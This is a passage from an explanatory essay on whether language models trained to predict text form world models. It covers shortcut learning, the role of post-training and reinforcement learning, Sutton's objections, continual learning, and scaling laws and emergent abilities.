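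*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated four of the tasks with o1, the first model OpenAI trained specifically to reason. It did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tests, but it was still more accurate on likely answers in all four tasks. So training by reward reduced the problem without removing it, at least in o1. That model is now two years old, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

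### Why shortcuts survive

These results are consistent because log loss rewards anything that predicts the training data, whether it is a world model or a shortcut. Training removes a shortcut only if the data contain enough cases where it fails. The Manhattan model's tracking of position deteriorated most on rides of at least 60 moves that were still at least 20 moves from their destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of its training data, compared with 5.4% of the test. If losing track of position added one bit of loss at each of them, it would raise the average loss by 0.001 bits in training and 0.054 bits in the test.

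The variety of the data also matters. In this comparison of the three taxi models, a "well-located" intersection is one that Beckmann and colleagues could identify at least 90% of the time:

| Training routes | Training tokens | Well-located intersections | Valid routes when 10% of moves were random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 13% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.7 billion | 17% | 3% |
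| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 99.6% | 100% |

A taxi on a shortest route never turns the wrong way, so a model can predict it without learning what to do after a wrong turn. A random walk goes everywhere, so to predict it a model has to know which streets leave each intersection. The random-walk model also had the most data, but that alone is unlikely to explain its better results, because the other two models performed similarly even though one had 14 times as much data as the other. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests showed the same pattern in Othello. A model trained on random games coped almost perfectly with unexpected moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately, though the championship model had also seen far fewer games.

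Human writing is a mix of both. Textbooks and published proofs go straight to the answer, like shortest routes. Forum arguments, drafts and bug reports wander more, and writing covers so many subjects that many simple shortcuts fail. A text predictor will therefore probably have good models of things that people describe from many angles, and rely on shortcuts for things they nearly always describe in the same way. These experiments generally support Branwen's argument that shortcuts predict less well than real models when the text is varied enough. But sometimes even varied data don't help. With the star-shaped maps, an easy shortcut left the model too little signal to learn planning.

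A network may also keep a shortcut alongside a better method. Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that Othello models reconstructing a board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They took this to suggest that the models group boards by what can happen next and neglect other details. The Manhattan model likewise forms similar representations of intersections with the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues found that this grouping appeared early in training, before the model could reliably tell the intersections apart. They also found that it later made the model's mistakes less harmful, because when the model confuses two intersections, a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

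### Telling them apart

Accuracy on ordinary examples can't distinguish a world model from a good set of shortcuts, since both predict those examples well. Unusual examples are a better test, but the Manhattan model failed on some of them despite having a good map. Researchers therefore also need to change something inside the network and see how its output changes. If Claude has a general representation of Texas, replacing it with California should change the model's answers about the governor, neighbouring states and coastline as well as the capital. If only the capital changed, the supposed representation of Texas would be little more than a link between "Dallas" and "Austin".

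Another useful test is how well a model learns a new task, provided the comparison is fair. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to predict which player had more discs on the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. It had evidently learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, even though it did poorly on their test of whether it treats identical boards alike.

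If many of a model's abilities depend on one world model, a single correction should improve them all, while separate shortcuts would each need their own correction. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the Manhattan model's position signal, its performance improved on all three tests they tried, which suggests that these abilities rely on a shared map. The orbit model implied a different law of gravity for every sample, so it looks much more like a collection of shortcuts.

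None of these experiments tested people on the same tasks, and human-level general intelligence doesn't require a perfect model of the world. Many experienced drivers couldn't draw an accurate map of their own city, and most people's intuitions about orbits are less accurate than Kepler's laws. But people can often notice that a habit has stopped working and switch to a slower method. Someone decoding a cipher might also guess the ordinary sentence at first, then count through the alphabet letter by letter and find that the guess doesn't fit.

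## Does predicting text produce a system that solves problems and pursues goals?

A model can represent the world well and still not do what its user wants. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a network to predict how text continues, and the text that follows a request often doesn't fulfill it. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Developers have to train it further to get an assistant that answers questions or finishes projects, and researchers disagree about how much of the assistant's ability this later training creates.

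### Ability that doesn't show

Kelsey Piper uses GPT-2 to demonstrate the problem in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She gave the base model the words "who was the president in 1880", and it continued, "and the first president ever to resign under fire", though no American president had resigned by 1880. It went on in the style of a history book and never named a president.

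GPT-2 is weak and may not have known the answer, but a perfect predictor could also fail to give it. Suppose the prompt is "Who was the American president in 1880?" and half of all pages with this line are quizzes that go straight on to the next question. On another fifth, somebody replies "just look it up". The remaining 30% give an answer, which is "Hayes" seven times in ten and otherwise "Garfield", who won that year's election but took office in 1881. The correct probability of "Hayes" is then:

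0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

The most likely continuation is another quiz question. The predictor may have enough information to identify Hayes, but it has no excess loss left to remove, so more training of the same kind won't make it give his name more often. A better prompt, such as the heading of an answer key, makes "Hayes" very likely by ruling out most of the unanswered quizzes and unhelpful replies.

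The blogger nostalgebraist (writing as nost, 2021) contrasts testing a base model with testing a mouse in a maze in *larger language models may disappoint you*. The experimenter puts food at the end of the maze, so the mouse has a reason to show what it can do. A prompt gives a base model no such reason, because its training rewarded it for guessing how a text continues, including any mistakes in the text. Much of the model's job is "figuring out which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now".

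One way to reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't show is to train it briefly on the task itself. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 mostly by putting 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt. On most tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received this extra training. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts brought out, or its extra size had added very little. nost later noted that automatic prompt tuning had made smaller GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, which suggests that ordinary prompts had not revealed everything the GPT models could do.

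Extra training can also teach a model something new, so it isn't a pure test of what the model could already do. But nost doubts that this matters much, because researchers get similar results when they adjust only a network's bias terms, which roughly amounts to turning existing patterns up or down. Prompts can also overstate a larger model's advantage in skill. A larger model is usually better at guessing which task the prompt's author has in mind, and this may account for part of its higher score.

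### A simulator of many characters

According to Astral Codex Ten, early writers on AI safety expected an AI to be an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued in *Simulators* (2022) that GPT models were none of these.

Janus compares a base model to the laws of physics. Both take a situation and produce what happens next, and neither pursues any particular outcome, but the characters in the text can have goals. Given a story about a smuggler, the model can work out whom he would bribe and how he would get a visa. If the next paragraph follows the border guards, it can work out just as well how they would catch him. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. A better simulator doesn't necessarily produce cleverer characters, since it also gets better at simulating foolish ones.

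On this view, a user gets good answers by describing a situation where someone would give them. Janus quotes a Reddit user who told GPT-3 to simulate a "supersmart version of itself" and immediately got the correct answer. For an unsolved problem, asking for an article from the future that contains the solution is probably a poor approach, even if the model continues the text as though it came from the future. Articles don't present results in the order people find them, and a model of limited power needs the intermediate steps. Janus recommends prompting the model to simulate the search for the answer instead.

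*Simulators* also considers whether a base model might have the goal of predicting well, which could lead it to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict. Janus sees no reason to expect this, because a GPT model doesn't generate text during pretraining. Its predictions never affect what it reads next, so training can't reward it for influencing anything. This is a good argument about base models, but it no longer applies once developers let a model write its own answers and reward it for the results.

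### What post-training changes

Post-training usually starts with people writing instructions and good responses, which the model trains on with log loss, as before. It is still learning to predict text, but now the text always contains a helpful reply. When Piper told GPT-2 to answer her question in iambic pentameter, it treated the instruction as part of a story about a Mrs. Taylor and her old letters. Today's assistants attempt the poem, although people on the internet almost never answer history questions in verse.

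The next step uses human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that accounts for their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores two points more than B, for example, people should prefer A 88% of the time. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training now makes high-scoring answers more likely instead of making the model match human text.

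When a problem has a checkable answer, a program can score the model's attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences. The reward depends only on the outcome, so the model can learn to write whatever reasoning leads to right answers, including reasoning that no person would have written.

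In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, a model minimizes log loss by answering "Canberra" only as often as people do. If the reward is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for anything else, it maximizes its average reward by always answering "Canberra". Rewards based on human preference fall somewhere in between, because raters who don't know the capital may prefer a confident "Sydney".

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If β is the strength of the penalty and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for an answer y, the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is:

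π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

The new model is then a reweighted version of the old one. If e^(1/β) is 1,000, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1,000. A 1% chance of answering correctly becomes 91%, but a chance of one in a million becomes only 0.1%. So even ideal training of this kind does little for problems the starting model almost never solves.

In Janus's theory, post-training selects a character. Assistants can still play other parts, as GPT-4.5 did when it passed the Turing test, so Alexander's claim in *Janus' Simulators* is too strong when he writes that ChatGPT "only ever simulates one character", the helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

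### Is the result still a next-token predictor?

An assistant still writes by drawing one token at a time from its probabilities. A reader commenting on Piper's article in The Argument is right, in this sense, that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage and that later training only shifts the probabilities. But by the chain rule, next-token probabilities can describe any source of text, including a person at a keyboard, so we can't infer from that description what the source can do.

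In another sense, too, the assistant is no longer a predictor. A base model's probabilities are forecasts of what somebody else wrote, but after training by reward they describe what the model itself is likely to write. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 99.9%, it will answer the question well, but that probability is a bad forecast of what people say.

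Piper also points out that chatbots can deliberately write text that is surprising but grammatical. She argues that prediction is therefore an ability they can use, even in reverse, rather than what they are. But a base model could probably write such text too if its prompt introduced a list of surprising sentences, because sentences that would be unlikely elsewhere are likely on such a list.

Scott Alexander adds, in an essay for Astral Codex Ten, that people are predictors in much the same way. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. A child learns to add partly because adding is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Alexander admits that this is oversimplified, but if it is roughly right, learning by prediction can't be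 what separates real thought from imitation, since people do it too.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that this leaves out motive. Besides predicting their next word, people have some reason for saying it and evaluate it before they speak. This distinguishes them from a base model, but less so from an assistant that has learned by reward to draft an answer, check it and start again. People also perceive the results of their own actions. Somebody who predicts where a tiger will pounce can jump aside and see whether it worked, while a model in pretraining gets no information about what its own output led to.

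### Does reward add ability or bring it out?

Piper credits almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see in AI to the training that comes after text prediction, while her critic replies that almost all of the information was already in the base model. Both could be right if later training mainly brings out what is already there. Yue and colleagues tested this idea with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then for that problem:

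pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Training turns it into a model that always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40:

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it gets enough attempts and someone can recognise a right answer.

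Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models they were trained from solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26% to 42.5% but lowered success within 256 attempts.

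A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to some of the hardest problems. In a competition for strong high-school students, they found seven problems that the base model had solved only rarely. One case was ambiguous, but the model had produced at least one valid solution to five of the other six. The results were similar in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests, although those starting models had already had some post-training.

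Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used. In a check on only two problems, a base model gave its trained version's solutions about as high a probability as its own most typical ones. Distillation, however, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, produced a model that outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. So post-training can add ability, at least when a stronger model already exists to learn from.

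The study left open whether much longer training by reward could do the same. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it got. On some mathematics benchmarks, however, the researchers saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. The starting model was also distilled, so the new ability came from training by reward on top of a good deal of imitation.

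Models can also struggle to learn from harder problems because they rarely solve them. In one set of experiments, Yue and colleagues' models made eight attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, all eight fail 99.2% of the time. Every attempt then gets the same score, and the model has nothing to learn from. A curriculum can help by starting with easier problems, or by giving the model part of a solution and gradually taking it away. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) restates Yue and colleagues' question as a claim in its title, so the question was still in dispute in mid-2026.

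The most plausible view at the end of 2026 is that short training on familiar kinds of problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and that longer or better-arranged training can add new ones. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of each has happened in the leading commercial systems without access to the base models. Piper had to use GPT-2 partly because OpenAI no longer offered a web page where people could try its base models.

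The distinction between adding ability and bringing it out is also less sharp than it sounds. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would solve any problem given an astronomical number of attempts. Greater reliability on small steps can amount to a new ability on long tasks. Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 95% raises the chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake from about one in a million to 36%.

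Reward can take a system beyond its human examples when the system has a reliable way to check its work. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics program that first trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

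### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, doubts that text prediction is even a good place to start. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025), he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't change them. He also argues that language models have no ground truth, because they learn what a person said in a situation but not whether it was the right thing to say, whereas an agent can act, see what happens and discover that it was wrong.

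Sutton is right that a base model has no goal in this sense, and Janus would agree. Patel replies that a model trained by reward to solve Olympiad problems has the goal of solving them. Sutton accepts this for mathematics, where a system can calculate the consequences of each step. He thinks the physical world is different because an agent has to learn what its actions lead to there.

Sutton's claim about ground truth is too broad. The actual next token is a fact, and some text, such as the doctors' notes in the earlier example, records what happened in the world. His point holds for text that records only opinions or advice, and for questions that only an experiment could settle.

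Patel's main reply is that pretraining gives reinforcement learning a starting point. Reward can only reinforce successes that occur. A network choosing at random among 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, while a pretrained model might do so once in ten. Sutton grants that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake, but says that in practice it always has been, because researchers become attached to the knowledge and neglect methods that could learn more. AlphaZero supports Sutton's view, since it discovered new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself, while AlphaProof supports Patel's because it started from human proofs.

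They also disagree about how much people learn by imitation. Patel argues that nobody could work out alone every step of hunting a seal in the Arctic and preparing it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agrees, but considers this a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. That may be true of how brains work, but much of what people mean by general intelligence, such as mathematics, law and engineering, depends on the part squirrels lack.

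Silver and Sutton make a stronger case against relying on human preferences. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can only reward recipes that sound good, so the system can't discover a better one that the expert underrates. If somebody bakes the cake and says how it tasted, the reward depends on the result. A system trained on human thought from a thousand years ago might have explained physics in terms of God. Training it to agree with the experts of the time wouldn't have corrected this, but experiments could have. This is a good reason to add experience to text prediction, but it doesn't show that text is a bad place to start. Silver and Sutton credit human data with giving language models a generality that earlier game-playing systems lacked.

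### Learning on the job

Sutton's remaining objection is that language models stop learning when people start using them. Their parameters normally stay fixed during use. He thinks the world is far too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. New employees, for example, become useful by learning what a particular client likes and how a particular company works.

A model can still adapt by using the text in front of it. Patel points out that a model working on a mathematics problem may try one approach and switch to another when the first isn't working. Developers also let assistants save notes from earlier conversations. But a model can read only a limited amount at once. Suppose the limit is a million tokens and a job produces 30,000 tokens of messages and documents a day. The model runs out of space after 33 working days and then depends on summaries, which may leave out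 details that later matter.

Continual learning, in which a system keeps updating its parameters as it works, would avoid this. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed, a former student of Sutton's, mentions the coding tool Cursor as a partial exception to the rule that models don't learn in use. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete feature, then updates the model in one large batch. This improves the shared model but doesn't let a customer teach their own copy something specific.

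Updating a model from one person's experience is harder because of catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters serve many purposes, so a change that helps with a new example can damage what the model learned before. Large, varied batches reduce the problem, but a single user doesn't produce them.

Sutton and Javed propose giving every parameter its own learning rate and keeping most rates very low, so that a new example changes only a few parts of the network. They also propose continually adding units with random connections, which the network can use to learn new concepts. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", though he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, on that belief and expect to need a couple of years to combine the parts of their approach. Javed doubts that anyone could add the method to an existing language model, because a network would have to learn from the start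 which of its parameters should change quickly.

How much this matters depends on the task. A person who can't form new long-term memories may still reason well and write a good report in an afternoon, but would struggle in most jobs. Notes can make up for forgotten names and decisions, but they help much less with skills. Javed gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

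## Does scale alone explain what large language models can do?

Sutton and Javed want to change how language models learn. Many of the people who built these models thought that existing methods were good enough and that the models mainly needed to be bigger. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen calls this the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have a design that works at any size, such as the transformer, they can "simply train ever larger NNs" (neural networks) on varied data. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of the data.

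The weak scaling hypothesis is that intelligence requires new methods as well as scale. In 2020 Branwen attributed it to DeepMind, which he thought was trying to reproduce a mammalian brain one module at a time, finding the right algorithm for each and then scaling it up. Getting from today's text predictors to general intelligence is mostly a matter of money if the strong hypothesis is true of text, but also requires inventing new methods if only the weak one is.

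### How loss falls with size

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its training data or the computing power spent on it. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the loss in nats per token is roughly:

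L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The second term is the cost of using a network of limited size, and the third is the cost of training it for a limited time on limited text. The team then built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives:

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats

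Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. OpenAI researchers had advised in 2020 that most extra computing power should go into size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and cost about as much to train, but it had read far less:

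| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited training | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The last model would take 100 times as much computing power as Chinchilla, and its loss would be only 0.12 nats lower. But if E is the entropy of text, that reduction would halve the loss in excess of E.

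### Is the floor the entropy of text?

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". If it does, we know how far any model is from perfect prediction, which the earlier sections treated as unknown. But there are good reasons to doubt that it does, and the first is the value of E itself.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of 240 models from the colours of the dots in one of the original graphs and refitted the formula. They got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants less accurate. With the new constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss rises only from 1.94 to 1.97 nats, but its excess loss drops from 0.25 to 0.16 because the floor is higher. The new fit still supports training on about 20 tokens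 per parameter, as Chinchilla did, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found this guidance robust.

More careful fitting may not settle the constants either. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that fit the data at least as well as the one from the usual procedure. When extended to 300 times the largest training run, these curves gave different estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss. Depending on the dataset, the highest estimate was between 14 and 146 times the lowest, a range that a single published curve does not show.

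Even an exact value of E would only tell us where one kind of model, reading one kind of text, stops improving. The entropy of the next token also depends on how much earlier text the reader can see, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how quickly it falls as the context grows. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore divides E into uncertainty that more context could remove and uncertainty that would remain. For example, if an earlier page says that the tea tin is empty, a reader who can see that page has less doubt about why Anna boiled water. More parameters and training tokens reduce neither kind of uncertainty. If some text is infeasible to predict, as lists of prime factors seem to be, E also includes that difficulty, although it isn't randomness.

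A fitted curve can also have a floor where we know there isn't one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes networks that learn to reconstruct a language model's internal activity. The researchers expected no floor, because a large enough network could reconstruct the activity perfectly. Yet their formula fitted the results much worse without a floor, and they didn't fully understand why.

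Comparisons of models' excess loss depend heavily on the estimated floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from public models given 512 bytes of context and estimates the floor at 0.593 bits per byte. The best of these models, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.682. With that floor, DeepSeek's excess loss is about twice Kimi's. If the true floor were 0.55, it would be only one and a half times as large.

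### Does lower loss bring ability?

By the original formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 3% lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Arora and Goyal (2023) explain in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* why such a small drop in loss can matter. Most of the loss comes from the entropy of text rather than the model's mistakes. If this entropy, E in the formula, is 1.69, Chinchilla's excess loss is 18% lower than Gopher's, which is a better measure of how many fewer mistakes it makes.

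Their example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". A person has no doubt about who feared violence, so if a model assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators, its one bit of loss is all excess. As Branwen also argued, lowering the loss tends to remove such faults.

Arora and Goyal assume that each piece of text requires a random combination of skills, and that a model's errors on questions about the text rise and fall with its excess loss. From these assumptions they prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. With 10,000 skills there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ combinations of four, too many for most of them to appear in any training set, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways absent from its training data. This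 supports the view that a predictor can go beyond its examples. But the theory assumes that loss is linked to understanding, which a sceptic would question.

Experiments support that link fairly well. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public models on knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured how well each model compressed recent text from the same area, such as mathematics papers for the mathematics tests. In each area, average test scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. The pattern held across models from different companies, with different sizes and training data. But this is a correlation between averages, and a developer who is good at lowering loss is probably also good at other things that raise test scores.

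Zhengxiao Du and colleagues had more control because they trained their own models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same text and tested them throughout training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On MMLU and some mathematical problems, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2 nats, and then they rose. That threshold applies only to their training text and tokenizer, so it can't be compared with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94.

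A threshold like this might come from the scoring rather than the model. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps come from the scoring. More than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, performance improved gradually with model size.

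nost found something similar with the names of American presidents. Small GPT-2 models rarely put the right name first, but it was often among their ten likeliest answers. Du and colleagues tried smoother scoring rules too, however, and still found thresholds, so scoring doesn't explain all of the jumps.

The jumps can matter in practice even when they result from how a task is scored, as Janus pointed out in reply to nost. Errors compound over a long task, so a smooth improvement in accuracy per token can make a previously useless tool work well.

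### When loss and ability come apart

Hong Liu and colleagues found the clearest evidence that scale can improve a model's abilities without lowering its loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), they trained models to fill in missing words in simplified artificial text for which they knew the lowest possible loss. Several models reached that minimum, but the larger ones, and those that kept training after the loss had stopped falling, learned later tasks better. Size and training time must have changed something that the loss didn't measure, possibly by leading to solutions that generalise better.

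The training text also matters. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied how a model's loss on one kind of text predicts its loss on another, including the text of test questions. Changing the model's size or even its architecture had little effect on this relationship, but changing the training data had a large one. This fits with Du and colleagues' result, since they trained all their models on the same text. Loss is a good guide for comparing the abilities of models with similar training data, but a poorer one for comparing a model trained on forum posts with one trained on textbooks.

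Forecasts of how models improve with scale have had mixed success. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a selection of programming problems. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) examined a wider range of tasks and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could reverse the trend.

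Later that year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy directly to training compute in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), for models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. This forecast the accuracy of larger models better than first predicting the loss and then using it to predict the score. The improvement could mean that the loss doesn't capture everything about how scale affects a task, but much of the gain may come from avoiding the errors of two separate fits.

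Performance on some tasks may not improve at all with scale. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* considers a business task that requires a lower loss than the uncertainty that remains once the model has all useful context. No amount of scaling will be enough for that task. The paper recommends redefining the task so that a person decides the subjective part.

### Fast enough to matter?

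A link between loss and ability doesn't tell us how much ability the next model will gain. nost saw this in 2021 and divided the enthusiasts' case for large language models into four premises:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding computing power and data, without any new ideas.
2. This could continue until the loss reaches the entropy of text.
3. Language modelling is AGI-complete. A model that understood every pattern in its text would have a large share of all human abilities, because it could write a textbook on an obscure branch of geometry or play every part in a debate between leading economists.
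4. Lower loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

nost accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. Even if perfect prediction requires general intelligence, most of the abilities that count might lie in the last sliver of excess loss. The Chinchilla formula shows how bad that would be. Halving the excess loss takes about 100 times the computing power, so reducing it a thousandfold would take ten halvings, or roughly 10²⁰ times the computing power.

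Enthusiasts believed the fourth premise because GPT-3 seemed so much smarter than GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen says that GPT-3 halved the loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asks what a further drop of about 30% would bring. These two losses appear to be in different units. Branwen calculated the first as log₂ 10, which is in bits, but the second comes from an OpenAI formula that seems to use nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.30, so GPT-3's was only about 25% lower. Even this comparison is rough, because the two models were probably tested on different texts. If anything, the correction helps the enthusiasts, because the further drop would be slightly larger in percentage terms than the one that had just impressed Branwen, whereas the uncorrected figures made it look much smaller.

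nost thought the smartness was mostly an illusion. Having read tens of thousands of samples from models of many sizes, nost found that each larger model made every kind of mistake less often without losing any of them. GPT-3 could write a plausible plot summary of a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up in hospital. GPT-4 would do this less often, nost predicted, but it would still do it. Future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language and might become parts of a general intelligence. They would also sound more like they were reasoning, but "little will come of it".

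The prediction of a large impact was right, and models do still contradict themselves. The prediction about reasoning was wrong for later systems. In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and current models complete software tasks that take people a week. However, these systems were also trained heavily by reward, and nost was writing about the effects of lower loss. GPT-4 is a fairer test. It scored 86% on MMLU, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams and the finished model averaged 74.0%, so post-training added almost nothing to these scores. Pretraining can evidently bring large gains at a price that companies will pay, although OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or data, and better data may explain some of the improvement.

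nost had already begun to retreat by the time the essay came out. A note from November 2021 mentions early results from BIG-Bench, in which some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The essay had claimed that this almost never happened.

### What GPT-4.5 added

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders, put its pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. It had post-training as an assistant but no training to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), compares it with an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model:

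| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 31% | 38% | 61% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so scaling was still working. But o3-mini, which was probably much smaller and cost users a small fraction of the price, did far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and programming. It did far worse than either model on factual questions, where a model has to rely mostly on what is stored in its parameters. Karpathy felt that everything about GPT-4.5 was a little better in ways that were hard to point to, and nost had felt much the same when moving from one GPT-2 model to the next.

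Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI seems to have found that more post-training on a smaller model was a better use of its money at the time. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, since scaling up reinforcement learning could soon push training compute back up.

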